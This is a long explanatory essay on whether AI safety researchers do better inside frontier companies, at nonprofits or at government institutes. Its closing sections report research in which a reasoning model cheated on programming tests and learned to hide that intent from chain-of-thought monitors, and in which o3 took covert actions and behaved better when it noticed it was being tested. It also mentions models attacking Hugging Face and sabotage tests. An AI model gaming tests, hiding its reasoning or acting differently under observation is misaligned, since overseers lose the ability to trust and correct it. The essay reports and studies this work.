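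If he is right, a better learning method would also make AI easier to align. It would certainly make AI more capable, and that might happen before alignment became easier. A model that learns quickly from a few examples could also learn an aim that its developers never intended, and then pursue it competently. Researchers would still need ways to detect this, such as the searches and tests that Superalignment had planned. SSI may be working on them, but it has not said so. Sutskever said that the effects of much better generalization on alignment were "still unanswerable".

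The two projects also aim at different kinds of AI. In 2025 Sutskever complained that the industry had become "locked into" the idea of self-improving AI, which is similar to Superalignment's automated alignment researcher. He would prefer an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", and thinks this may be easier to build than one that cares only about people. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so a system with this aim would not necessarily keep humans in charge. Sutskever accepted that this might not be the best criterion. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems, but did not know how to impose one.

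SSI has kept Superalignment's goal but dropped, or at least stopped talking about, most of its methods. It is better described as a new agenda from one of Superalignment's two leaders than as its successor. Leike's team at Anthropic is much closer to being the successor.

### What outsiders can check

SSI has published no safety research. FutureSearch found no model, product or paper from the company in the 29 months after its founding, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) also found no notable models or papers. Employees may be listed as authors on papers elsewhere, but the company has not presented any as its own work.

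Sutskever is deliberately keeping his ideas private. When Patel asked how to train models that learn more as people do, he said he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Secrecy makes sense because rivals with far more compute could copy a valuable idea within months, and publishing it could be dangerous if it really does lead to superintelligence.

These reasons apply less to safety findings. A test that catches deceptive models, for example, would be useful to every company and need not reveal how SSI trains its own models. Sutskever told Patel that a short list of alignment ideas for companies to draw on would be helpful. SSI could contribute to such a list without revealing its learning method, although its safety work may be hard to separate from that method if it consists mainly of improving generalization.

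Outsiders usually judge whether a research agenda has survived by reading its papers, testing the models it has influenced and seeing what other researchers do with its methods. They can do none of this with SSI. The public record would look the same whether its safety research was flourishing, had shrunk to a couple of people, or had turned into capability research under its old name. The $32 billion valuation does not help, because investors can make money from a powerful model whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

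Nvidia is the only company to have announced that it has seen SSI's research. NVIDIA (2026) said it made the deal after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", and described that research as a new direction towards "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". Nvidia presumably saw enough to consider the work worth a large investment. But it sells chips to SSI, and it published no assessment of the safety work that others could examine.

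Secrecy also limits who could use the research if SSI fails. Superalignment at least left its weak-to-strong paper behind. If SSI closed tomorrow, only about 50 people would know its results, and its investors or creditors might control the files.

### The model that did not appear

In the summer of 2026 it seemed that SSI might soon release a model. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company would launch its first model in August. On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had access to a new model, which he did not name, that would be the most important release of the year. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, linked both his remark and an unverified rumour to SSI. The rumour was that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough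 in continual learning, which means learning after training has ended.

The next day, Globes reported that SSI would launch within days and that some investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It also described a technique that lets a model update its weights while it reads a document. SSI did not confirm any of these claims.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) had not released a model by late November. Fresh rumours in October also came to nothing, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% in August to 3%. It gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have released nothing by the end of 2028, and thinks the first release will most likely be a paper or a public demonstration.

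A paper or a demonstration would barely weaken the original argument. SSI would get some of the public attention that Sutskever now thinks is valuable, without having to support customers. A paid model would be a bigger change. SSI would have to set aside chips to run it and hire staff to support it, which are the costs Sutskever listed when he explained why SSI could do so much research with so little money. Customers would compare the model with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors would expect a better one to follow. But outside researchers could finally test something SSI had made.

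They might find those tests hard to interpret if the model learns continually. A developer normally tests a model before release and then keeps its weights fixed, so the results still apply to the model in use. If the weights change with use, the model may lose old abilities or safety training as it learns new skills, and results from launch day may no longer apply a month later.

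## The case for nonprofits and government institutes

SSI has no customers, but it has investors and still intends to build a superintelligence. A researcher who wants to avoid both investors and building a superintelligence can work for a nonprofit or a government institute. Few of these organisations train frontier models, and they don't depend on selling one. They have much less money than the companies and often need the companies' permission to study the best models, but their researchers may have more freedom to choose questions, publish the answers and criticise a company's product.

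### The argument for independence

A company has good reason to favour safety research that helps with its next model. It has less reason to give chips and staff to work that might become useful in several years, or only if today's methods fail. A nonprofit can choose its research questions by how important they are.

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British government's AI institute. When he left DeepMind in 2023, he believed most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer, with its scale and access to models. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls that "a bad take". He still thinks some work is easiest inside a company, such as research that needs full access to the internals of the best models. But he argues that people there come to see such work as the important part of the field, and that groupthink helps keep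 their efforts within "a fairly narrow space of available strategies". Irving was about to start a nonprofit when he wrote this, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but he had also worked both in companies and in government.

Independent researchers can also publish results that a company would rather keep private. Miles Brundage and Daniel Kokotajlo both complained about limits on publishing at OpenAI. A nonprofit has no product launch that publishing could harm, though it may have other reasons to hold back a dangerous finding.

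The public has more reason to trust an outsider's assessment of a company than the company's own. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. If OpenAI had investigated alone, readers could not have told whether its commercial interests had shaped the findings. But outsiders have interests too. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

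In an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told employees who truly put safety first that "it is time for you to leave". He wrote that "AI safety research has been deprioritized" while the companies pushed towards AI that improves itself. He also argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because these efforts can conflict with making the next model easier to ship. Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, since employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public.

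The letter also invited readers to join organisations like his own. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in 2025 "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives", as he put it in *Introducing LawZero*. It is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. Bengio believes he can turn such a predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to the summary of his interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, critics doubt that the guarantees would hold up in practice and worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late because frontier models advance quickly and are expensive to match.

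The governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in October 2026, so a nonprofit can raise large sums. But LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, came from academia and was not continuing a project that a frontier company had abandoned. Rishub Jain's move from Google DeepMind is a better test of whether a nonprofit can support that kind of project.

### Human and AI judges at Google DeepMind

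Jain worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and joined the company's AI safety team in 2023. He studied how people and AI systems could judge an AI's output together. This is a form of scalable oversight, and it matters because companies train models on judges' ratings. If a judge misses an error, training may reward the model for making it.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described the approach in a December 2024 blog post, *Human-AI Complementarity*. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave the full results in a 2025 paper of the same title. Bloomberg later said the research was about finding vulnerabilities in models, but the paper's experiments were about checking facts.

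The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Skilled raters had already labelled each one accurate or inaccurate. An AI judge searched the web for evidence on each sentence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the judge 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the judge's confidence by the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

The AI judge was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People the team hired online averaged 75.1%, or 80.6% by majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. The team therefore let people decide those 280 sentences and left the rest to the AI, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

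That was a gain of 1.6 percentage points. It could not have been much larger, because people decided only about 15% of the sentences. Even if they had judged all 280 perfectly, the combined score would have been about 93.5%.

The researchers then tested nine ways for the AI to help people. When people saw the AI's verdict and its reasoning, they tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. They did better when they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found. In a larger test, this kind of help raised the combined score to 91.3%.

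The improvement looks larger when measured as a reduction in errors. The AI alone got 12.3% of the sentences wrong, and the best combination got 8.7% wrong, over a quarter fewer. A company might not pay hundreds of people for that improvement in an ordinary product. It might if the errors were missed signs of sabotage, but a result about fact-checking may not carry over to sabotage.

The benefit of the AI's help also shrank in a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unassisted accuracy rose to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Combining their verdicts with the AI's was still more accurate than either alone, at 90.3%. Jain and colleagues concluded that the right way to combine people and AI is a "moving target".

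### From DeepMind to Sampura Research

The small advantage over AI-only judging discouraged some of the team, according to *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Deccan Chronicle. Jain felt there was much more to explore, but his colleagues disagreed, and he left the team. He continued the work in his own time, spending some of his own money on compute, and left DeepMind in May 2026.

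Jain's case is milder than Superalignment's. The people he needed to work with lost interest in his agenda, but nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that managers repeatedly refused him chips or broke a promise to him. He also disagreed with the company on other matters, taking part in a union drive and joining employees who warned about military uses of AI.

Jain first thought of becoming an independent researcher, and asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover his expenses. Jake Mendel, a programme officer there, told Bloomberg that the funder encouraged Jain to "come back with a more ambitious proposal". Jain responded by starting the nonprofit Sampura Research with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. They have raised $6.5 million and have pledges for another $4.2 million. Coefficient Giving's support covers 18 months of work.

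Jain says he will have more resources for this work at the nonprofit than he had at Google. That is plausible because hardly any of the billions of dollars Google spends on AI went to his project. A researcher with a neglected idea can be better off at a small organisation that spends its whole budget on that idea.

Sampura's first aim is to build better judges. Its founders plan a public leaderboard that compares people, AI systems and combinations of the two, to find out where human input helps most. They also want to build a tool that lets ordinary people report when an AI agent goes wrong.

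### Whether the idea deserved a second chance

Jain's colleagues may have been right. As AI judges improve, people will probably outperform them in fewer cases, so asking people will help less. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better partner alone. People are also slower than AI and cost more.

DeepMind's safety researchers also had practical reasons to be selective. Rohin Shah, who heads the company's AGI safety and alignment work and co-wrote the 2024 blog post, told Wiblin in December 2025 that the bigger challenge was getting safety work implemented within a frontier company's competing constraints. He wanted more practical research that companies would use. A method that needs hundreds of human raters for a gain of 1.6 points would be unlikely to meet that standard.

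But accuracy is only part of the case for human judges. An AI judge may share blind spots with the model it is judging, while people make different mistakes. A sufficiently capable AI judge might even help the model deceive its developers. Jain argues that a model is less likely to learn to exploit holes in the oversight if people are involved from the start. The DeepMind experiments produced a modest result, but they could not test this argument, which is his best, because the model that wrote the sentences had not been trained to get past the judge.

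Bridgers and colleagues also argued in the 2024 post that people would have to stay involved because only people can settle what people value. On the Alignment Forum's copy of the post, a reader named Charlie replied that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would say, so the committee would not need to meet. That works only if the prediction is accurate, and developers would need a trustworthy way to check it.

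Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told Bloomberg that the industry already relies too much on general benchmarks. She thinks researchers should test AI for the specific ways people use it, just as regulators approve a drug for a particular illness and type of patient. A leaderboard of general-purpose judges could miss failures that matter in a hospital or a school.

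Jain and Jacob accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI. DeepMind could reasonably decide that its researchers had more valuable work to do, and a funder could still reasonably pay about $11 million to find out whether the idea works at a larger scale. A clear negative result would also be useful, but it might be awkward to announce because Sampura exists to pursue this one idea, and its founders have more to lose from dropping it than DeepMind did.

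### Nonprofits that former OpenAI staff founded

Several people who left OpenAI started nonprofits for other kinds of work. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to study how to tell whether an AI model could threaten its human creators (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Much of ARC's work is theoretical, including its research on how to elicit the knowledge a model has learned.

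Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led a team at ARC that tested whether models could do dangerous things, such as acquire money or copy themselves to other computers. In 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its independence from the companies helps it recruit. Joe Benton, who was about to join METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

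Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The project forecasts how AI will develop and is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Like policy research, forecasting needs little compute and can rely largely on public evidence.

Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier companies. He said he learned at OpenAI that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts on safety, and that "they kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI studies what audit standards should be but does not carry out audits. Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to do that.

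When AVERI launched, Brundage and more than 30 other researchers published a paper proposing four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 resembles the limited outside testing that companies already allow, and Level 4 would give governments enough certainty to base a treaty on. Brundage thinks insurers, investors and large customers could demand audits even if no law requires them. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Kahn reported that the donors included current and former employees of frontier companies, but no executives.

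None of these organisations set out to rebuild Superalignment's programme of experiments. METR depends most on the companies because it needs access to their models, and the auditors that AVERI wants to encourage would depend on them for the same reason.

### What a government institute can offer

The British and American governments announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Irving agreed to join the British one the next month and started in April 2024. He gives two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to know about the risks while they could still act. He also thought very few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy, and that he would have more influence there than on a company's safety team. All but one of the people he consulted agreed.

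Another of Irving's reasons was that safety research at a company can speed up AI development as well as make AI safer. He thought the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but the trade-off made him uneasy from day to day. At the institute, he was confident that his work was good overall.

At first he worked mainly on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. By the end he spent about 80% of his time advising teams across the institute and 20% on alignment. The move gave him a bigger role in policy but took him away from the kind of research he had led at DeepMind.

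A government institute gives researchers a direct route to policymakers. In his first days there, Irving helped with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. He says the institute's research has since informed important policy choices, though much of this happens in private and outsiders can't check it. A charity can publish the same analysis, but officials don't have to include the charity in their discussions.

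A government institute can also work with intelligence agencies that have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and companies have reasons to cooperate with a government that may later regulate them. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced an expanded research agreement between Google DeepMind and the institute in December 2025. In 2026 the institute tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. But neither the British nor the American institute began with legal power to make a company hand over a model, so their influence depends partly on goodwill.

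The British institute also funds research elsewhere. In July 2025 the government launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for work on alignment, interpretability and controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). The fund later grew to £30 million. Amazon's cloud business offered free computing credits, and the other partners included Canada's AI safety institute and Anthropic, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Few charities could assemble such a group. But Anthropic also makes the kind of models the institute evaluates, so even a government body does not work entirely apart from the industry.

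### New names and mandates

Both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025. On February 14 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes like fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In October the institute appointed Adam Beaumont, the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. Hersey (2025) saw the appointment as a further step towards defence and away from the institute's original purpose.

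The institute's alignment research nevertheless continued. The government launched the Alignment Project five months after the change of name, and in April 2026 the institute reported on tests of whether AI models would sabotage safety research. Irving wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen over time, because good results earned the institute more freedom. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became its director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The British mandate changed a great deal for researchers who studied bias, but less than the new name suggests for those worried about losing control of AI.

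The American change was more openly political. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and presented this as a move away from regulation. CAISI would test AI systems for threats to national security, assess foreign systems, help companies develop voluntary standards, and resist foreign rules it considered burdensome to American companies.

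Christiano joined the American institute in 2024 as its head of AI safety and stayed on at CAISI as a senior technical adviser. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he worked across the two administrations on evaluating frontier models and reducing their risks. So at least some of the technical work survived, but its official purpose changed because voters elected a different president. A government researcher doesn't have to worry about a product launch, but a new minister can redirect the work much as a company's managers can.

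Irving left the British institute in 2026 for family reasons and returned to California, where he helped start a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. That June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that it brought together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory. The founders are backing several theoretical and experimental approaches at once because they don't think any single one is very likely to succeed. They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models, but feared being drawn into the same urgent work as everyone else there. They also thought it would be easier to raise the alarm from outside if they found only obstacles.

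### Christiano's seat on the OpenAI board

Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to Сизов, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He called these rough expressions of his beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it did what the situation required. A developer can slow down, strengthen its safeguards and share evidence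 about risks without waiting for a law.

A month later Bengio told safety-minded employees to leave companies like OpenAI. Christiano had returned as a board member rather than an employee, and a board member can refuse a company's managers in a way that a researcher on their payroll usually can't. He still asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by its "externally verifiable behavior and results", so he did not expect his presence on the board to settle whether the company was safe. The appointment also limited his work for the government. He kept his position at CAISI, but he had to withdraw from everything there that concerned OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models, including other companies' models.

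## The case for staying inside

People who argue for staying at a frontier company think it can reduce the risk from AI if its leaders act well. The company has the newest models, the data on how people use them, and the authority to delay or cancel a launch. A researcher who resigns loses influence over all of this, and the company continues with one fewer person arguing for caution.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided to scrap a model called Astra 6.1. The newsletter Transformer thought it looked like the right decision but argued that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it. Until someone else has that power, though, people inside the company make such decisions, and former employees can only comment on them.

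### Influence before a launch

Long before launching a model, developers make many decisions that affect its safety, such as what data it learns from and which behaviour its training rewards. A researcher who works alongside them can ask them to change those decisions, while one who first sees the finished model has fewer options, such as adding a filter or asking for a delay. Outsiders often get the model even later, when customers are already using it.

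Mark Chen defended merging OpenAI's safety and research teams in July 2026 by telling staff it was "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development", The Next Web reported. Chen was defending his own reorganisation. But even Yoshua Bengio, in his letter urging safety-minded employees to leave, accepted that those employees had far more information and resources than the public.

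Being close to decisions doesn't guarantee influence over them. Ilya Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team while he was the company's chief scientist, and the team still couldn't get the compute it wanted. So the case for staying depends on how often managers follow safety advice that requires them to give something up.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a careful defence of working at a frontier company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), which explains why he was leaving the funder now called Coefficient Giving to help design Claude's character. He was joining a company, but most of his reasons also apply to staying at one.

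Carlsmith thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to do some useful things. They can study alignment on the most capable models and share the results, publish demonstrations of alarming behaviour, set an example in how they test for danger, and support good regulation. At the right moment, they could also switch a great deal of AI labour to alignment research. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals, and he tentatively thinks the benefits outweigh the harm of its contribution to the race.

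He doesn't think the case for working there depends on that view. As a first approximation, he writes, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful company does harm. But one person's work can push in a different direction from the company's. He gives Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, as examples of employees who seem right to be there. This part of the argument is much weaker for employees who make models more capable, since their work pushes in the same direction as the company's.

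Carlsmith also considers the objection that safety-minded people should focus on slowing or stopping AI development, and that they can do this better from outside. He agrees that such restraint is extremely important. But he thinks people also need to learn how to make AI safe, because a pause mainly provides more time for that research. Insiders can also help bring about restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence that a model is dangerous.

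He puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and believes that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thinks the best available plan amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. A commenter on the essay complained that it read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic.

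Carlsmith's most important doubt is in a footnote, where he says he is "wary of impact stories" in which Anthropic does the right thing at serious cost to its commercial success. An insider may well persuade a company to run another test or publish a worrying result. Persuading it to give up a launch, or a fifth of its chips, is much harder, and Leike's dispute with OpenAI was over this kind of sacrifice.

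### Pressures on those who stay

An insider's judgement may also change. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Carlsmith's essay asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic, since he could lose a great deal of money if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for the time being, partly because he could donate some of the money, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

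An Anthropic employee replied that the value of his shares hardly affected what he argued for inside the company. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Others thought that spending every day with colleagues who share a belief might distort someone's judgement more than money does. One commenter suggested that owning shares might even help in an internal argument, because a person who calls for a costly safety measure and stands to lose money from it is harder to dismiss.

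Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to speak before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said that if he could no longer write as much as he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. Few junior researchers have the reputation to get such terms.

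Knowing when to give up is also hard. The LessWrong discussion quotes Holden Karnofsky, who was asked what level of capability should make Anthropic stop. Speaking for himself, he said that no particular level would settle it. He would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he thought the answer would depend on what a pause could achieve politically. This position is sensible, but it makes resignation easy to keep postponing, because the evidence will usually be unclear.

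Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his former colleagues in an interview with Time that Bengio quotes. He said people there accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. If he is right, many of the safety-minded people who stay are not using the influence that is supposed to justify staying.

### Exit and voice

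The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). In a passage reprinted in the journal *The Social Contract*, Hirschman (1994) wrote that voice was "fatally weakened" when a firm lost its most quality-conscious customers, or an organisation its most valuable members.

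Albert Hirschman used Nigeria's railways as an example of how departures can weaken the pressure to improve. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the customers most likely to complain about the trains were the first to send their goods by lorry instead. Public schools had the same problem when the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private schools. Those who remained were less inclined to demand improvements.

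OpenAI's safety staff partly fit this pattern. The Superalignment team lost both of its leaders within days, and many other people who worked on AGI safety left that year. The researchers who stayed had fewer senior colleagues to argue for them. But Hirschman's point counts against leaving only if voice could still have worked. Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders before he resigned, and Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, which cost him his board seat.

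Hirschman also observed that organisations can more easily resist internal democracy when their members have many opportunities to leave, because managers can tell anyone who dislikes a decision to go. Dario Amodei similarly says that people who disagree with their company's leaders should leave and carry out their own vision. AI researchers have many other job offers, so a manager can say this to them without seeming harsh. Those offers also make a threat to resign more credible, which gives valuable researchers some bargaining power, but they lose it once they resign.

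Some exits also work as voice. Hirschman thought that the hippies, by withdrawing from society conspicuously, were partly trying to influence the people they had rejected. Leike's posts about OpenAI's safety culture and Coxon's public resignation reached far more people than an internal memo would have. Using voice inside a company can also be riskier than leaving. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 fell out with the company while they still worked there.

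### What happens to people's work when they move

Leaving may also make a researcher's own work worse. Studies of Wall Street analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, give some idea of how much.

In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The stars were analysts whom the magazine Institutional Investor had ranked among the best in an industry, based on a survey of professional investors. The researchers compared these rankings with the analysts' moves between banks. Of the analysts who changed employers, 46% did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average after a move and had not recovered five years later.

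Analysts seemed likely to keep their skills when they changed employers. Most worked in or near New York, covered the same industry after a move and kept the same clients. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85% said that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer. But one analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that his old assistant could have found in under an hour.

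The size of the loss depended on where the analysts went and whether they went alone. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, reported these results:

| Type of move | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| To a firm with lesser capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| Alone, without team members | Among the largest declines |
| To a firm with equivalent capabilities | Decline for two years |
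| To a firm with better capabilities | No significant decline |
| With other team members | No significant decline |

Moving as a team doesn't guarantee success, however. Groysberg and colleagues describe an executive who took 70 people with him to another bank when Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990. Most of the stars among them left within two years because they couldn't rebuild their business.

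AI safety researchers probably depend on their employer even more than analysts do, because they can't rebuild a frontier model the way an analyst can rebuild a spreadsheet. The results suggest that Leike chose one of the safer kinds of move, since Anthropic had comparable models and already employed people in his field. A researcher who leaves alone for a small nonprofit looks more like the analysts whose work suffered most, at least if the research needs a lot of compute.

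However, the studies compare analysts who moved with analysts who stayed and presumably kept their banks' support. A researcher whose agenda has lost its compute doesn't have that option, so even a 20% decline might be better than staying at a company that refuses to run the experiments. Groysberg and colleagues also warn against generalising too far from a single profession, and client rankings measure something very different from research quality.

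### Firms founded on rejected ideas

Research on new companies is more favourable to leaving. Economists call a firm a "spinoff" if its founders came from another firm in the same industry. In *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs*, Klepper and Thompson (2010) argue that many of these founders left because of disagreements about strategy.

A 2009 working paper describes leading examples from the car, semiconductor and laser industries. In one, the laser company Spectra-Physics looked into making a smaller version of its helium-neon laser but decided against it. A manager who had worked on the project left and co-founded Uniphase, which developed the laser for hand-held scanners and succeeded. The founders in these cases were often senior managers or top engineers, and most needed outside money.

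The laser industry offers evidence beyond the famous cases. In *Entry by Spinoffs* (2005), Klepper and Sleeper studied every firm that entered the industry up to 1994 and found that knowledge inherited from parent firms shaped what spinoffs did at first. In a review of the evidence, *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005), Klepper and Thompson report that roughly one in six of the 465 entrants whose origins could be traced were spinoffs, and that these survived much longer than other start-ups. Klepper and Sleeper looked closely at eight of the spinoffs. In five, the founders left to develop a technology they had worked on at their old employer, which had chosen not to pursue it.

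Klepper and Thompson also built a mathematical model of how disagreements lead to spinoffs. Each manager *i* has an estimate, θᵢ, of the best strategy, and the firm adopts *x*, an average of the estimates weighted by each manager's influence. Manager *i* believes the firm loses (θᵢ − *x*)² in value by not adopting θᵢ, and leaves once this loss reaches *k*, the cost of starting a new firm.

In some of the model's firms, one manager has better information than the others, who don't realise it. These firms still do better on average than similar firms without such a manager, because even advice that colleagues only partly follow improves the strategy. This supports staying, since a safety researcher who loses most arguments may still make the company somewhat safer. But the model assumes that the dissenter knows better, so the strong performance of the new firms is, as Klepper and Thompson put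 it, "virtually built into the model".

Laser makers differ from safety researchers in two main ways. First, they can start again with less money. Uniphase could develop a small laser without first spending billions of dollars, but a new frontier AI company can't avoid that expense, so most safety researchers whose ideas lose support have to join an existing organisation or choose work that needs less compute. Second, a laser company learns whether it was right from whether customers buy its lasers. There is no such test yet for a method of controlling superhuman AI, so a new safety organisation can survive for years on a bad idea or run out of money while pursuing a good one.

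Spinoffs that preserve old work may be a closer comparison. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that founders have often left to continue with a technology their employer was abandoning. Leike similarly left to continue an existing agenda, but he joined another company instead of founding one.

Departures can also harm the organisation left behind. The 2005 review cites a study by Damon Phillips, who found that Silicon Valley law firms were more likely to fail after a spinoff than comparable firms without one. A frontier company is unlikely to fail because a few safety researchers leave, but its safety research might, so what happened at OpenAI after May 2024 is important.

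### OpenAI's alignment research after Superalignment

A research agenda does not benefit from frequent changes of leadership, and this one had several at OpenAI in just over two years. The company first gave responsibility for it to John Schulman, a co-founder, who left for Anthropic about three months later. Johannes Heidecke became head of safety systems in 2024, and his work included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web. When he left in July 2026, Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

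Researchers at OpenAI nevertheless kept working on some of Superalignment's questions. In March 2025 Bowen Baker, who had co-written the weak-to-strong paper, and several colleagues there published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They found that a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by getting round the tests instead of solving the problem. A weaker model, GPT-4o, could often catch the cheating by reading this reasoning. This is a practical case of a weaker system supervising a stronger one, which was Superalignment's central problem.

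The researchers then tried penalising the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, it learned to hide the intention and carried on cheating. They concluded that developers should avoid training directly against the monitored reasoning, even though this means tolerating some bad behaviour. OpenAI published this conclusion, which was a useful warning for the whole industry.

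OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. Their September 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, described training a model to read and reason about rules against deception before it acts. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. But the model often recognised that it was being tested and behaved better when it did. The researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

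These papers are good evidence for staying. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from customers, so an outsider could not have done Baker's experiments without the company's help. Reasoning models also came out after Superalignment had ended, so researchers who stayed could study a kind of system that team had never planned for.

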